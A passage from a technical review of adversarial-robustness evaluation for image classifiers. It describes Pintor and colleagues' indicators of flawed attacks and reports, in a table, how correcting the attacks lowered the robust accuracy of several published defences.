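Before the attack, they check the gradients and the stability of the loss on ten images. After the full run, they check for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure. If the attack still fails, they try the unconstrained attack on ten images.

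They applied the procedure to several defences, using 100 images for each. Earlier work had already shown that most of the original tests of these defences were wrong. They added deep neural rejection to check that the indicators also work on defences that detect adversarial inputs. The table shows five of the defences, and its last two columns give the robust accuracy under Auto-PGD without any of the remedies.

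| Defence | Main problems found | Remedy | Original test | After remedy | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Unavailable gradients | Use the logits | 95% | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| k-winners-take-all | Unstable loss, silent success, incomplete optimisation | Average gradients, keep the best input, add iterations | 67% | 9% | 35% | 28% |
| Random input transformations | Unstable loss, silent success, incomplete optimisation | As above | 32% | 0% | 12% | 12% |
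| Ensemble diversity | Incomplete optimisation | 100 steps instead of 10 | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Deep neural rejection | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | Add iterations, avoid the rejection class | 75% | 3% | 2% | 20% |

Auto-PGD alone was enough for the ensemble, where the only problem with the original test was too few steps. It could not make up for an unstable loss, and on two other defences it succeeded with one loss but did much worse with the other. An adaptive step size therefore does not replace these checks.

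The tests triggered no indicators on two control models, a normally trained network with 0% robust accuracy and an adversarially trained one with 48%. However, the corrected attack on the k-winners-take-all defence still showed incomplete optimisation on 6% of the images, so the defence's measured robust accuracy of 9% may be too high.

The unconstrained test's warnings were more doubtful. Pintor and colleagues ran Auto-PGD on six published robust models, and for each model the test failed on at least two of the ten images. They concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. On the Carmon model, the test failed on four images with cross-entropy and three with the DLR loss. But the later attacks described in earlier sections brought that model's accuracy only about 0.1 percentage points below the AutoAttack result. A failed unconstrained attack is therefore a reason to try another loss,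 but it doesn't show how wrong the reported accuracy is.

RobustBench instead flags an evaluation if Square Attack, which uses no gradients, leaves lower accuracy than the gradient-based attacks. Pintor and colleagues point out that this check can miss flawed evaluations, because finding adversarial examples without gradients is harder and takes more computation. They also caution that their own indicators detect only known kinds of failure, so a stronger attack may still succeed even when no indicator is triggered.
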